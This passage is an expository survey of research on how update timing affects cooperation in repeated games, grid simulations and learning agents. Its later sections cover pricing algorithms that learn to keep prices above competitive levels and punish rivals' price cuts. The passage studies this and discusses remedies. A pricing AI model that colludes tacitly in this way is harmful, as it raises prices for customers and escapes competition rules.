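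Full backward reasoning would predict no cooperation even with very many rounds. Both players would defect in the last round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea instead assume that people don't bother about small losses. Suppose a player never defects first but retaliates after a delay of τ, measured as a share of the minute. If defecting alone pays x and mutual defection pays y, this player loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with perfectly timed defection. With x = 14 and y = 4, that is 0.08 points in continuous time, where people took about 0.6 seconds to respond to a defection, but a whole point with eight rounds. With some further assumptions about when players stop cooperating, this gives a median cooperation rate of

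1 − √2 × τx / (10 − y), or zero if this is negative.

The behavior within each minute fits this explanation. Among pairs that didn't start in mutual cooperation, 95% reached it, typically within three seconds. Players who stopped cooperating for good usually did so in the last three seconds. After earlier defections, the defector was the first to return to cooperation in 82% of cases.

The ability to respond quickly seems to matter more here than asynchronous choices. In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of rounds from 2 to 60. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the rounds became shorter, and with one-second rounds it came close to the continuous level, even though players saw each other's choices only after each round.

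Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, isolated the effect of reaction time in a different game, where two players each decide when to enter a market. The experimenters froze the clock when one player entered so that the other could respond without delay. Behavior then differed greatly from behavior in discrete rounds. According to the standard theory, even a tiny reaction delay should remove this difference in some settings. Long delays brought behavior close to that in discrete rounds, but with short delays it stayed close to behavior with no delay. A model of foresighted people should therefore include how quickly they can react, and shouldn't assume that they carry backward reasoning all the way through.

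### Choosing between a myopic and a foresighted model

An agent whose objective counts only the immediate payoff of each action is myopic, however well it predicts other agents' behavior. If later payoffs also count, one can compare how long the agent's choice lasts with how soon others react. Foresight makes little difference if the agent can reverse its choice before others respond, or if the interaction ends before they do.

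The number of agents matters too. In a large anonymous population playing the coordination game, B is the safer prediction with or without foresight. For two agents that can see each other's plans before a distant deadline, the models make different predictions, so testing the agents directly is worthwhile.

One test pairs the agent with a scripted partner that starts at B. The agent is told that its choice will last for three periods and that the partner will copy it after the first. Choosing A then earns 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 in total, and choosing B earns 6, so a foresighted agent should pick A, while a myopic agent keeps B. In a second version, the partner never leaves B, so a foresighted agent should keep B too. An agent that picks A in both versions may just be attracted to the highest payoff in the table. If it picks A only when the partner will copy it, and goes back to B when the choice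 lasts for a single period, the foresighted model fits better.

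## Predicting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that best-respond to current play will defect regardless of update timing, while foresighted agents may cooperate if others can react quickly enough. Many agents instead copy successful neighbours, react to how the last round went, or learn from experience which action has the higher payoff. For these agents, the timing of updates can affect whether cooperation survives.

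### Cooperation on a grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. Each agent played against its eight neighbours and a copy of itself. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned b from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. Each agent then adopted the strategy of whoever had the highest total payoff among its neighbours and itself. All agents updated simultaneously. For some values of b, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns, and the share of cooperators settled at about 32% from almost any start. The mathematician Karl Sigmund cited these results as evidence that territoriality favours cooperation among living things.

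In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that natural populations seldom have a global clock that makes everyone update at once. On a 99 by 99 grid of agents with a single defector in the middle, their simulation with simultaneous updates reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern. They then let one random agent update at a time, using scores that reflected the current state of the grid, and kept the average number of updates per generation the same. Within about a hundred generations, every agent was defecting. The same happened from any starting grid with at least one defector.

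The shifting patterns appear when b is between 1.8 and 2. To see why timing matters in this range, suppose b is 1.85 and a long straight border separates cooperators from defectors.

| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Defector on the border | 3 | 5.55 |
| Cooperator on the border | 5 | 6 |
| Cooperator further back | 8 | 9 |
| Defector at a corner of a block of defectors | 5 | 9.25 |

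A defector on the border has cooperating neighbours that score 6 and defecting neighbours that score 5.55, so it switches to cooperation. If everyone updates together, the whole row switches and the border moves forward and stays straight. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it each gain a fourth cooperator to exploit, and their scores rise to 7.4, while the best-scoring cooperators nearby have 7. The new cooperator therefore switches back at its next update, unless the border has changed by then.

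Defectors advance at corners because they score 9.25 there, more than a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators. With simultaneous updates, defectors gain ground at corners and cooperators regain it along straight edges, so neither side wins. A cluster that grows one agent at a time has a ragged outline with many corners and few straight edges, which favours defectors.

Huberman and Glance also had players update one at a time using outdated scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation remained in the end. The border example suggests why. While the scores are out of date, the other defectors in the row still compare 6 with 5.55, so they too switch to cooperation, and the row can move forward even though its members switch one by one. Delays can therefore partly reproduce the effect of simultaneous updates, although Huberman and Glance warned that a system with delays may not behave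 like a simultaneous one in other respects.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators can survive solo updates at other values of b. At b = 1.7, for example, the defectors next to a lone new cooperator score only 6.8, while nearby cooperators score 7. The new cooperator keeps cooperating, its neighbours in the row switch to cooperation, and the border moves forward one agent at a time. A defector at a corner scores 8.5, which no longer beats 9. A square of four defectors therefore stays the same size under any timing, because each cooperator around it has a neighbour that scores 9.

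Later comparisons by Christoph Hauert, by Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez, and by Carlos Grilo and Luís Correia covered more games, networks and copying rules. Solo updates can raise cooperation, lower it or hardly affect it, depending on the game, the network, the copying rule and how noisy the copying is. Nowak and May's agents always copy the highest scorer, so they always choose a score of 7.4 over a score of 7. In many other models copying is noisy. An agent compares its payoff with that of one other agent, and the logit rule gives the probability that it copies that agent. At beta = 1, a lead of 0.4 makes copying only 60% likely, so the small differences in score that decided the contest on the border matter much less.

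### Getting out of mutual defection

Two defectors can reach mutual cooperation in one step only if they update together. With the payoffs used earlier, each earns 1 when both defect. An agent that switches alone gets 0 and the other gets 5, but if both switch, each gets 3.

For some simple rules, the timing of updates determines whether agents can escape mutual defection. An agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last choice after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. If two such agents are both defecting and both update, they switch to cooperation, earn 3 each and stay there. If only one updates, it switches to cooperation and gets 0, while the other gets 5 and keeps defecting. The first then switches back at its next update. Without mistakes, agents that update one at a time never get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

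A small amount of synchrony makes cooperation much more common. Let q again be the probability that both agents update when either does, and suppose that 1% of updates are mistakes. The table shows the long-run share of time that both agents cooperate. Tit-for-tat agents copy the other's current choice each time they update.

| q | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one at a time) | 25% | about 50% |
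| 0.01 | 39% | about 50% |
| 0.1 | 77% | about 50% |
| 1 (always together) | 96% | 25% |

Synchrony hurts tit-for-tat agents because they try to match each other. Like agents in a coordination game, they can get stuck swapping roles when they always update together. If they update one at a time, the next update ends a mismatch, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. Knowing only that two agents reciprocate is therefore not enough to predict whether synchrony will help them cooperate.

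### Reciprocity when players act in turn

So far, each update has changed a single action. Agents that play repeatedly can also have longer-lasting strategies, such as tit-for-tat. It then matters both when the agents act and when they replace the strategy that determines their actions. For example, a pair might act in turn every minute and change strategy once a month.

*Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) compares pairs of players who act in turn with pairs who act simultaneously. Cooperating has a cost c for the player and gives its partner a benefit b. A strategy specifies the probability that a player cooperates, given what it and its partner each did last.

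They first asked which strategies can sustain full cooperation. Two players with the same strategy must always cooperate, and neither may be able to gain by changing strategy alone. Let f be the probability that a player cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected. Let r be the probability after both defected, and s the probability after the player defected and its partner cooperated. If actions contain no mistakes and b and c never change, the strategy must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and f must satisfy

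f ≤ 1 − c × r / (b − c) and f ≤ 1 − c × s / b.

These conditions limit how forgiving a player can be. A tit-for-tat player can forgive defections at most half the time if the benefit is twice the cost, and at most a third of the time if the benefit is 1.5 times the cost. If it forgives more often, its partner would do better by always defecting. Win-stay, lose-shift meets the conditions only if the benefit is at least twice the cost, because it cooperates again after mutual defection, so a permanent defector can exploit it every other turn.

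Some forgiveness is useful, however, because real players make mistakes. When two strict tit-for-tat players act in turn, one accidental defection leads the partner to defect on its next turn. The first player then defects in response, and both keep defecting until another mistake occurs. If they act simultaneously, the same accident leads them to take turns defecting, which lowers their payoffs less when the payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1.

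### Adding a changing environment

In many situations, defection also damages a resource that both players use, as when herders overgraze a shared pasture. Sun and colleagues modelled this with two environments, a good one and a poor one, and cooperation gives a larger benefit in the good one. The players' last two actions determine the chance that the environment is good on the next turn.

In the main version, a defection by the player who acted last always makes the environment poor. If that player cooperated but the other had defected the turn before, the environment is good with some fixed probability. If the benefits in the two environments differ by at least the cost of cooperating, any strategy that keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation can sustain mutual cooperation. Even a player that cooperates unconditionally is then safe from exploitation, because a partner who cooperates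 receives the larger benefit minus the cost, which is at least as much as the smaller benefit a partner receives by always defecting.

To test whether cooperation would also arise on its own, Sun and colleagues simulated populations of 50 players who copy successful members or occasionally try a random strategy. Cooperation had a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2 in the good environment and 1.5 in the poor one. Players who acted in turn cooperated 48% of the time when the environment responded to their actions, compared with 28% when it was always good and 13% when it was always poor.

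In a changing environment, players generally cooperated less when they acted in turn than when they acted simultaneously. Earlier studies with fixed environments had found similar levels of cooperation under both. To make the comparison fair, Sun and colleagues gave both versions the same average chance of a good environment after one player cooperated and the other defected. The exceptions were cases where the latest defection always made the environment poor and a single act of cooperation after a defection restored it seldom or only about half the time.

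Sun and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation partly to uncertainty and mistrust between players who act at different times. This probably doesn't explain the simulations, because the simulated players follow fixed probabilities and hold no beliefs about each other. Their other explanation fits the model better. Players who act in turn, unlike those who act simultaneously, can face different environments in the same round, so a defector can leave its partner with more of the damage. The exceptions are consistent with this, since they occur when the environment responds immediately to the latest defection.

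In these simulations, only one member of the population changes strategy at a time, whether the two players in a pair act in turn or simultaneously. The difference in cooperation therefore comes from the timing of actions within each pair.

### Evolving strategies in a large population

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) compares populations that change strategies all at once with populations that change one member at a time. In both cases, players act simultaneously within each round.

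In the main version, each member of a population plays a long repeated game with at least one random partner. Everyone then updates, either by adopting a new random strategy, with a small probability, or by comparing payoffs with another random member, using the noisy comparison given above. A strategy based on the previous round consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round, while one based on the previous two rounds has 16. The random strategies often contain probabilities close to 0 or 1, because most successful strategies do. Without this bias, the process worked much worse.

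Large populations with frequent random changes cooperated even when the payoffs made this very difficult. When cooperating meant giving up about 95% of what the other player gained, populations with a memory of two rounds typically cooperated 54% of the time if they had 100 members, 97% if they had 1,000, and 99% if they had 10,000. In populations of 1,000, remembering a single round was enough to reach the highest possible payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas tested. In some of these games, players do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating, and there the population learned to alternate.

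How random strategy changes affect cooperation depends on population size. Once nearly everybody cooperates, players who punish defection do no better than players who forgive everything, so the population can drift by chance towards forgiving too much, which lets defectors take over. In a large population, frequent random changes slow this drift by maintaining a variety of reciprocating strategies. With a one-round memory and 1,000 members, periods of cooperation lasted around 50,000 generations at a moderate rate of random changes, about 2.5 times as long as when changes were very rare. In populations of 100, random changes only shortened these periods. In populations of both sizes, more frequent changes also ended periods of defection sooner, up to a point, by producing reciprocators that could invade.

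Nowak then replaced simultaneous updates with asynchronous ones. At each step, one randomly chosen member updated its strategy and two randomly chosen pairs played. He measured efficiency on a scale from 0, the lowest average payoff possible in the game, to 1, the highest. Across prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, hawk-dove games and games in which cooperating is always better, average efficiency was 0.95 with 100 members and 0.98 with 1,000. The gap between the two population sizes was largest in the prisoner's dilemma, where random drift made cooperation less stable in the smaller population.

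The high efficiency therefore doesn't depend on everyone updating together. But we can't tell exactly how much timing matters by comparing the two versions, because they also measure success differently. In the simultaneous version, members compare payoffs from the current generation. In the asynchronous version, each member's payoff is a running average in which its latest game counts for half. A member keeps this average when it changes strategy, so after one game with the new strategy, half of the average still comes from earlier games.

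Timing probably matters less in a mixed population than on Huberman and Glance's grid because cooperators have no border with defectors to maintain. On the grid, a cooperator could survive only if its neighbours switched at the same moment. In a mixed population, a reciprocator meets random partners, so its success depends on how common other reciprocators are, whether or not they adopted their strategies at the same time.

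### Learning from batches of experience

Reinforcement learners that update after each batch of experience don't copy others, but random errors in their estimates can affect which outcome they reach. According to Martucci and colleagues, Barfuss and Meylahn found in 2023 that these errors roughly doubled the frequency of cooperative outcomes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, compared with learning without them.

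In November 2026, Martucci and colleagues showed that the size of each update can also change how often learners end up cooperating, even when their estimates are exact. Their agents keep a value for each action in each situation and usually take the action with the higher value. After each batch, an agent moves its values towards the newly learned ones by a fraction called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, it switches straight to its new best response.

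The agents distinguish only two situations, which gives each of them four possible strategies:

| Strategy | After mutual cooperation | After any other round |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect |
| Anti-grim trigger | Defect | Cooperate |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Agents also act at random some of the time. This lets two grim-trigger players, who would otherwise defect forever after one defection, return to cooperation by chance. For a range of payoffs and discount factors (the weight of the next round relative to the current one), there are two equilibria, one in which both agents always defect and one in which both play grim trigger.

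### Why full switches lead to cooperation a quarter of the time

Within that range, grim trigger is the best response only to itself, and always defecting is the best response to each of the other three strategies. Suppose all 16 pairs of starting strategies are equally likely and agents switch fully when they update, but each sometimes keeps its old policy by chance.

- If both start with grim trigger, they stay there. This is one pair.
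- If neither does, both end up always defecting. This covers nine pairs.
- If exactly one does, the outcome depends on who switches first. The grim-trigger player wants to defect, while the other wants to adopt grim trigger. Each is equally likely to switch alone first, and if both switch together, they are in the same position with their roles reversed. The six pairs of this type therefore reach cooperation half the time.

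The cooperative equilibrium's basin of attraction is thus (1 + 6/2)/16, or 1/4. The probability of keeping an old policy does not affect this share, as long as it is the same for both agents.

Smaller update steps don't change the equilibria, but they let agents pass through strategies that a full switch would skip. An agent that is learning to always defect instead of always cooperating has to change its action both after mutual cooperation and after rounds in which either agent defected. If its values move gradually, it may change its action after defections first, and so play grim trigger for a while. Two agents that both start by always cooperating can therefore end up at the cooperative equilibrium, which is impossible if they switch fully.

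Martucci and colleagues prove that under gradual updates, the cooperative basin is always between 1/16 and 3/4. The lower limit comes from the one pair that is certain to cooperate, in which both agents start with grim trigger. The upper limit excludes the four pairs in which each agent starts with either always defect or anti-grim trigger, because these can never reach cooperation. The proof doesn't show that any game attains either limit.

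### What decides the direction

Suppose agent 1 starts by always defecting and agent 2 starts with grim trigger. Agent 1 is learning to cooperate after mutual cooperation because agent 2 would reciprocate, while agent 2 is learning to defect in the same situation because agent 1 would not. The outcome depends on which agent changes its strategy first.

Let g be the advantage of cooperating that agent 1 is learning, and d the advantage of defecting that agent 2 is learning. At the start, agent 1's values favour defecting by x and agent 2's favour cooperating by y. If the learning rate is very small, each agent closes the distance to its new values at a speed proportional to what remains. With time measured in units of 1 divided by the learning rate, the agents change their actions at

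ln(1 + x/g) for agent 1 and ln(1 + y/d) for agent 2.

Agent 1 changes first if x/g is smaller than y/d. If x and y are equally likely to take any value in the same range, the chance of reaching cooperation is

g / (2d) if g is at most d, and 1 − d / (2g) if g is larger.

The action with the larger advantage prevails more often, because values that have further to move also move faster as they cross zero. With full switches, the size of the advantage doesn't matter, because an agent switches to the better action however small its advantage.

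In one of the payoff settings that Martucci and colleagues simulated, mutual cooperation pays 0.8 and mutual defection 0.5, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator 0. If agents choose at random 10% of the time, d is 0.485. The advantage of cooperating, g, depends on how much the agents value later rounds. Their formulas give the following results for very gradual updates:

| Discount factor | g | Chance of cooperation from this pair | Cooperative basin over all pairs |
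|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 2% | 16% to 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.377 | 39% | 22% to 56% |
| 0.95 | 1.466 | 83% | 30% to 64% |

With full switches, the chance of cooperation from this pair is 50% and the basin over all pairs is 25% in every row. Gradual updates therefore make cooperation less likely from this pair at the two lower discount factors and more likely at the highest. The formulas give only a range for the basin over all pairs, and this range is entirely above 25% only at a discount factor of 0.95.

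The simulation results for the mixed pair matched the formula closely at a learning rate of 0.01, and the formula still predicted them well at rates below about one half. Across all starting pairs, the cooperative basin grew as the discount factor approached 1 and random actions became rarer. In one of the largest shifts, it grew from 25% to a little over 60%.

Gradual updates also make agents less likely to switch policies at the same time. With full switches, two agents that update after the same batch may change their policies together and exchange roles. With very small steps, both still adjust their values after each batch, but they almost never change their actions after the same one. A log of their policies would then show them switching one at a time, even though they update their values simultaneously.

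These simulations used exact values, as if each batch were infinitely long. With finite batches, the errors that Barfuss and Meylahn studied would also affect which agent changes first, especially when x/g and y/d are close. Martucci and colleagues have not yet measured how much these errors change the basins. Predicting what actual learners will do therefore requires test runs at their batch size, started from both sides of the line where x/g equals y/d.

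## Predicting collusion among pricing algorithms

A seller's pricing algorithm usually chooses among many prices, not just a high one and a low one. Most of the studies in this area simulate similar markets, and several use exactly the same one. Two firms sell competing products that cost 1 each to make. Some customers buy the cheaper product, some stay with the one they like better, and some buy neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

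exp(4(2 − p₁)) / (exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

If each firm picks its best price given the other's, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 per period. If they price like a single monopolist, each charges about 1.92 and earns 0.337. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, each is tempted to undercut the other, because cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would raise its profit to 0.41 and reduce the other's to 0.20.

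The collusion index measures how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 if both firms charge 1.47, 0.71 if both charge 1.70, and 1 if both charge 1.92. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives 0.4 as the benchmark for random prices in this market. A high index doesn't prove collusion, which to economists means that firms keep prices high because a price cut would provoke retaliation. Researchers therefore also force one trained algorithm to cut its price and watch how the other reacts. Antitrust law typically targets explicit agreements, so algorithms that learn to collude without communicating may not break it.

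### Q-learning

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value for each price in each situation. After charging a price, the algorithm revises that price's value:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight of the next period's profit relative to the current one. At δ = 0.95, a price that earned 0.3 in every period would end up with a value of 0.3/0.05, or 6. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes explores by charging a random one.

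The situations an algorithm can distinguish determine what it can learn. A memoryless algorithm has one value for each price, so it can't respond to its rival's price. An algorithm that remembers both firms' last prices can learn to answer a price cut with a low price. With 15 possible prices, it has 225 situations and 3,375 values to learn, and it revises only one value at a time.

### Pricing in turn and pricing together

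In 1988, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed two firms that take turns setting prices. Each price lasts for two periods, and each firm responds only to its rival's current price. If the firms care enough about the future, two kinds of equilibrium exist. In one, both charge the same high price, and undercutting it sets off a price war. In the other, they gradually undercut each other until one returns to a high price and the cycle starts again.

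In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) instead had Q-learning algorithms set prices simultaneously. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of many combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average collusion index was between 0.7 and 0.9. When they forced one algorithm to undercut, its rival cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. This punishment made more than 95% of the forced price cuts unprofitable. The index fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

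Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had Q-learning algorithms play Maskin and Tirole's alternating game. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and 241 of these reached the monopoly price. With 25 possible prices, almost no runs ended in an equilibrium, and most produced price cycles with average profits still above the competitive level. One of the two algorithms always made the costly jump back to a high price, and the other took advantage of it.

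Algorithms can keep prices high whether firms set prices simultaneously or take turns, if they can see what their rival charges. But when firms take turns, a firm that has just set its price must keep it while its rival responds. Calvano and colleagues note that this assumption is controversial, because software can change prices very quickly and a temporary commitment may itself make coordination easier.

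### Varying the degree of synchrony

In August 2026, Conjeaud and colleagues published simulations that cover the range between these two extremes. They vary q, the probability that both firms update when either does, and give the algorithms one of three kinds of information:

- Memoryless algorithms know nothing about the rival's price.
- Algorithms in the average-price condition know their own last price and the average price the rival has charged since their own last update.
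- Algorithms in the current-price condition know their own last price and what the rival charges now.

The memoryless algorithms choose among 20 prices and explore at a constant rate. Conjeaud and colleagues ran 100 simulations of these for each combination of q and exploration rate. The algorithms with memory choose among 15 prices and explore less over time. The researchers ran only 10 simulations of these for each value of q.

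The test for punishment forced price cuts in the trained algorithms and recorded both firms' next 30 prices. It did the same with algorithms that had updated only once and so behaved almost randomly. It then measured how similar the price paths were, allowing for reactions that had the same shape but different speeds, and checked whether a clustering program could separate the trained algorithms from the nearly random ones. If the program can't separate them, the trained algorithms have no recognizable punishment pattern.

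| What an algorithm knows | Always together (q = 1) | One at a time (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rival | High prices if exploration is low | Close to competitive |
| Rival's average price | High prices and punishment | Index barely above that of random pricing, hardly any punishment |
| Rival's current price | High prices and punishment | High prices and punishment |

If random pricing gives an index of around 0.4 here too, prices in the average-price condition, which are barely above random, are still well above the competitive level, even though no threat of punishment keeps them there. Ten runs are enough to reveal a difference as large as the one between the average-price and current-price conditions, but too few to pin down the value of q at which punishment disappears. Conjeaud and colleagues give two different figures for the number of forced price cuts per run, ten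 in the main text and five in the appendix.

### Why memoryless algorithms need synchrony

Memoryless algorithms can't punish a rival for cutting its price, but they can keep returning to high prices if they update together. This can happen in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where each firm earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. For simplicity, suppose the algorithms value only current profit and have a learning rate of 0.1.

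Suppose both firms have been charging the low price for a while, and each values the low price at 2.05 and the high price at 2. The value of the high price doesn't change while neither firm charges it, but the value of the low price keeps falling towards 1. After the next update it is 0.9 × 2.05 + 0.1 × 1, or about 1.95, which is below 2. If both firms update together, both switch to the high price and earn 3, which raises the value of the high price to 2.1. They keep charging it until exploration leads one of them to discover that undercutting earns more.

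If only one firm updates, it switches to the high price alone and earns 0. Its value for the high price falls to 1.8, and it goes back to the low price. The rival earns 5, which raises its value for the low price to about 2.35 and makes it even less likely to switch. Each failed attempt cuts the first firm's value for the high price by 10%. After seven failures, that value is below 1, which is what the firm earns when both charge the low price, so the firm tries the high price again only when it explores.

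Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by switching from simultaneous to one-at-a-time updates in the middle of a run. Two memoryless algorithms, each choosing between two prices, alternated between phases of high and low prices during the first 100,000 updates, which were simultaneous. After the switch, the algorithms kept their rules and everything they had learned, but their values for both prices fell steadily, and they ended up charging the low price most of the time. Conjeaud and colleagues present one run as representative and used an exploration rate of 20% to make the phases shorter and easier to see.

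For memoryless algorithms, the collusion index falls as the exploration rate rises from a low level, because random price cuts keep interrupting the high-price phases. At very high rates the index rises again, but only because randomly chosen prices are often high.

These results complicate Klein's suggested remedy of requiring all firms to update at exactly the same time. In his alternating game, this rule would prevent collusion as long as the algorithms are memoryless, meaning that they can't respond to past prices. But Conjeaud and colleagues found that memoryless algorithms reach high prices precisely when they update together. Calvano and colleagues found only modest profit gains for memoryless algorithms that update together, but their algorithms explored a lot at first and gradually stopped. Anyone recommending such a rule would first need to know how the firms' algorithms explore.

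### Seeing the current price or an average

An algorithm that observes its rival's current price can punish a price cut at its next update, much as the firms in Maskin and Tirole's model do. It doesn't need to update at the same moment as its rival.

An algorithm that sees only its rival's average price between updates can miss a price cut. Suppose the rival lowers its price from 1.90 to 1.50 halfway between two of the algorithm's updates. The average is 1.70, the same as if the rival had charged 1.70 throughout. If the rival cuts its price just before the update, the average hardly changes. The algorithm then can't learn when to punish or when to return to a high price. This problem doesn't arise when the firms always update together, because each price then stays constant between updates and equals its average.

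This is the most likely reason for the difference between the two conditions, though Conjeaud and colleagues did not test it separately. But they did map how trained algorithms with only four available prices would behave from every starting pair of prices. With current prices, or with average prices and simultaneous updates, most price cuts were followed by very low prices and then a return to a single high-price resting point. With average prices and separate updates, there were two resting points, both with little collusion, and no clear punishment stage.

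Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that adding random delays to price updates could reduce collusion, but their results imply this would do little against algorithms that can read competitors' current prices. For those, they recommend restricting how firms collect each other's prices, or having platforms publish prices averaged over time. Customers could still see current prices, which help them find the cheapest seller.

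### Learning only about the price charged

The memoryless firms in the example return to the high price only because its value stays at 2 while they charge the low price. If they could also work out what the high price would have earned against a rival charging the low price, which is nothing, its value would fall along with the low price's value and never overtake it. Such algorithms stay at the low price even if they always update together.

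In the work of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, an "asynchronous" algorithm learns only from the price it has charged. In their simulations, firms that also learned about other prices usually ended up near the competitive level. High prices among memoryless algorithms therefore require both that the firms update at the same time and that each learns only from the price it has charged.

It is less clear whether algorithms with memory also need to learn this way. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, replying to Asker and colleagues in *Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute the disagreement to exploration. They argue that algorithms that learn only about the price they charge still learn genuine collusion if they explore randomly rather than mechanically.

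Frick used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in which neural networks estimate the value of every price at once, so an observation about one price also changes the estimates for others. The two firms set prices simultaneously, and each based its price on both firms' last prices. After 50,000 periods, 36% of the forced price cuts were unprofitable because the rival punished them. Learning about many prices at once therefore doesn't rule out collusion. But the average index was only about 0.3, and most price cuts were still profitable, though typically by only a few hundredths of a percent or less.

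### Trial and error in step

Even simpler rules can lead to high profits if firms experiment at the same time. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler studied firms that choose how much to sell and follow a rule called win-continue, lose-reverse. A firm keeps changing its quantity in the same direction while its profit rises, and reverses direction when its profit falls.

The two producers from the Stackelberg example each sell 4 and earn 16 in equilibrium. If only one cuts its quantity to 3.9, its profit falls to 15.99, so it raises its quantity again. If both cut to 3.9 in the same period, each earns 16.38, so both keep cutting until each sells about 3 and earns 18, the monopoly outcome.

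The firms can start moving in the same direction on their own. Suppose one starts by selling 4.1 and the other 3.9. Their profits are 16.40 and 15.60, so the first keeps raising its output and the second switches from cutting to raising. In the next period they sell 4.2 and 4.0, both profits fall, and both start cutting together. If the firms instead take turns, and each compares its profit just before and just after its own move, they return to about 4 each from any starting point, because each comparison shows only the effect of that firm's own change. They don't stay at 3 each because either firm can raise its profit there by selling a little more.

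Klein reports that Luis and Segismundo Izquierdo showed in 2015 that small changes to the payoffs can make this coordination break down. The same may be true of a result by Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai. Their algorithms try whichever price could plausibly be best. If demand contains little noise, both algorithms try the same prices at the same time, so neither collects data on how much it would gain by undercutting the other.

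### Firms that reprice at different frequencies

In a theoretical model by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, prices rise because one firm can change its price more often than the other. Suppose each firm has no production costs and sells 12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price units. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32.

Now suppose firm 1 can change its price only once a week, while firm 2 runs an algorithm that immediately picks its best response. For every unit firm 1 adds to its price, firm 2 adds a quarter of a unit to its own. Firm 1 therefore knows that it will lose fewer customers by raising its price than it would if firm 2 kept its price fixed.

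| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both price at the same time | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Firm 2 reprices faster | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Monopoly | 6.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

Both firms gain from the difference in speed, and the faster one gains more. When firms choose quantities, by contrast, the follower earns less than it would if both moved at the same time. In the pricing example the collusion index is 0.16, although neither firm threatens the other. The fast firm chooses its most profitable response, and the slow firm takes that response into account.

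Because both firms prefer unequal speeds to equal ones, Brown and MacKay predict that competitors will choose to reprice at different frequencies. They also present data from online retailers that fit the model. But the firms in the model know the market and each other's rules from the start, so it describes the effect of adopting such algorithms, not what the algorithms learn.

### Exploration that falls with profit

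The way firms explore can also determine which equilibrium they reach in the long run. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, studied firms that explore less when they expect higher profits. Each firm holds a belief about its rivals' strategies and plays a slightly noisy best response to it for a long phase. At the end of the phase, it may test whether its belief fits what it has observed. If the belief fails the test, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it, but explores by drawing a new one with probability

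ξ^f(V).

Here ξ is a small number, V is the profit the firm expects over time, and f is any positive, increasing function.

Suppose that in the coordination game ξ is 0.1 and f(V) equals the payoff per round. At (B,B), an agent earns 2 and explores with probability 0.1², or 1 in 100. At (A,A), it earns 4 and explores with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The agents therefore stay much longer at (A,A), even though (B,B) is risk-dominant. The number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium doesn't affect this result, because Wang and Wu assume that one firm's new belief can unsettle all the firms.

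The firm with the lowest profit explores most and is therefore most likely to end an equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove that, as ξ goes to zero, the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria in which the lowest value of f(V) is as high as possible. If the firms use different functions f, a firm that explores more at a given profit can shift the selection towards equilibria that suit it better.

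The same analysis applies to firms that repeatedly choose quantities and remember a fixed number of past rounds. Selling the competitive quantity in every round is still an equilibrium, but the firms explore more there because they earn less. In the two-producer example, each earns 18 if both sell 3. A producer that sells 4.5 instead earns 20.25 once, a gain of 2.25. If both then sell 4 for two rounds, it loses 2 in each, which outweighs the gain if the next round counts for more than about 67% of the current one. Remembering two rounds is therefore enough to sustain the monopoly outcome here if the producers can see each other's quantities exactly.

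If firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds, have accurate information about their rivals and use suitable learning parameters, then in every stochastically stable outcome the lowest-earning firm earns more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their joint profit can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Remembering more rounds never lowers the selected minimum value.

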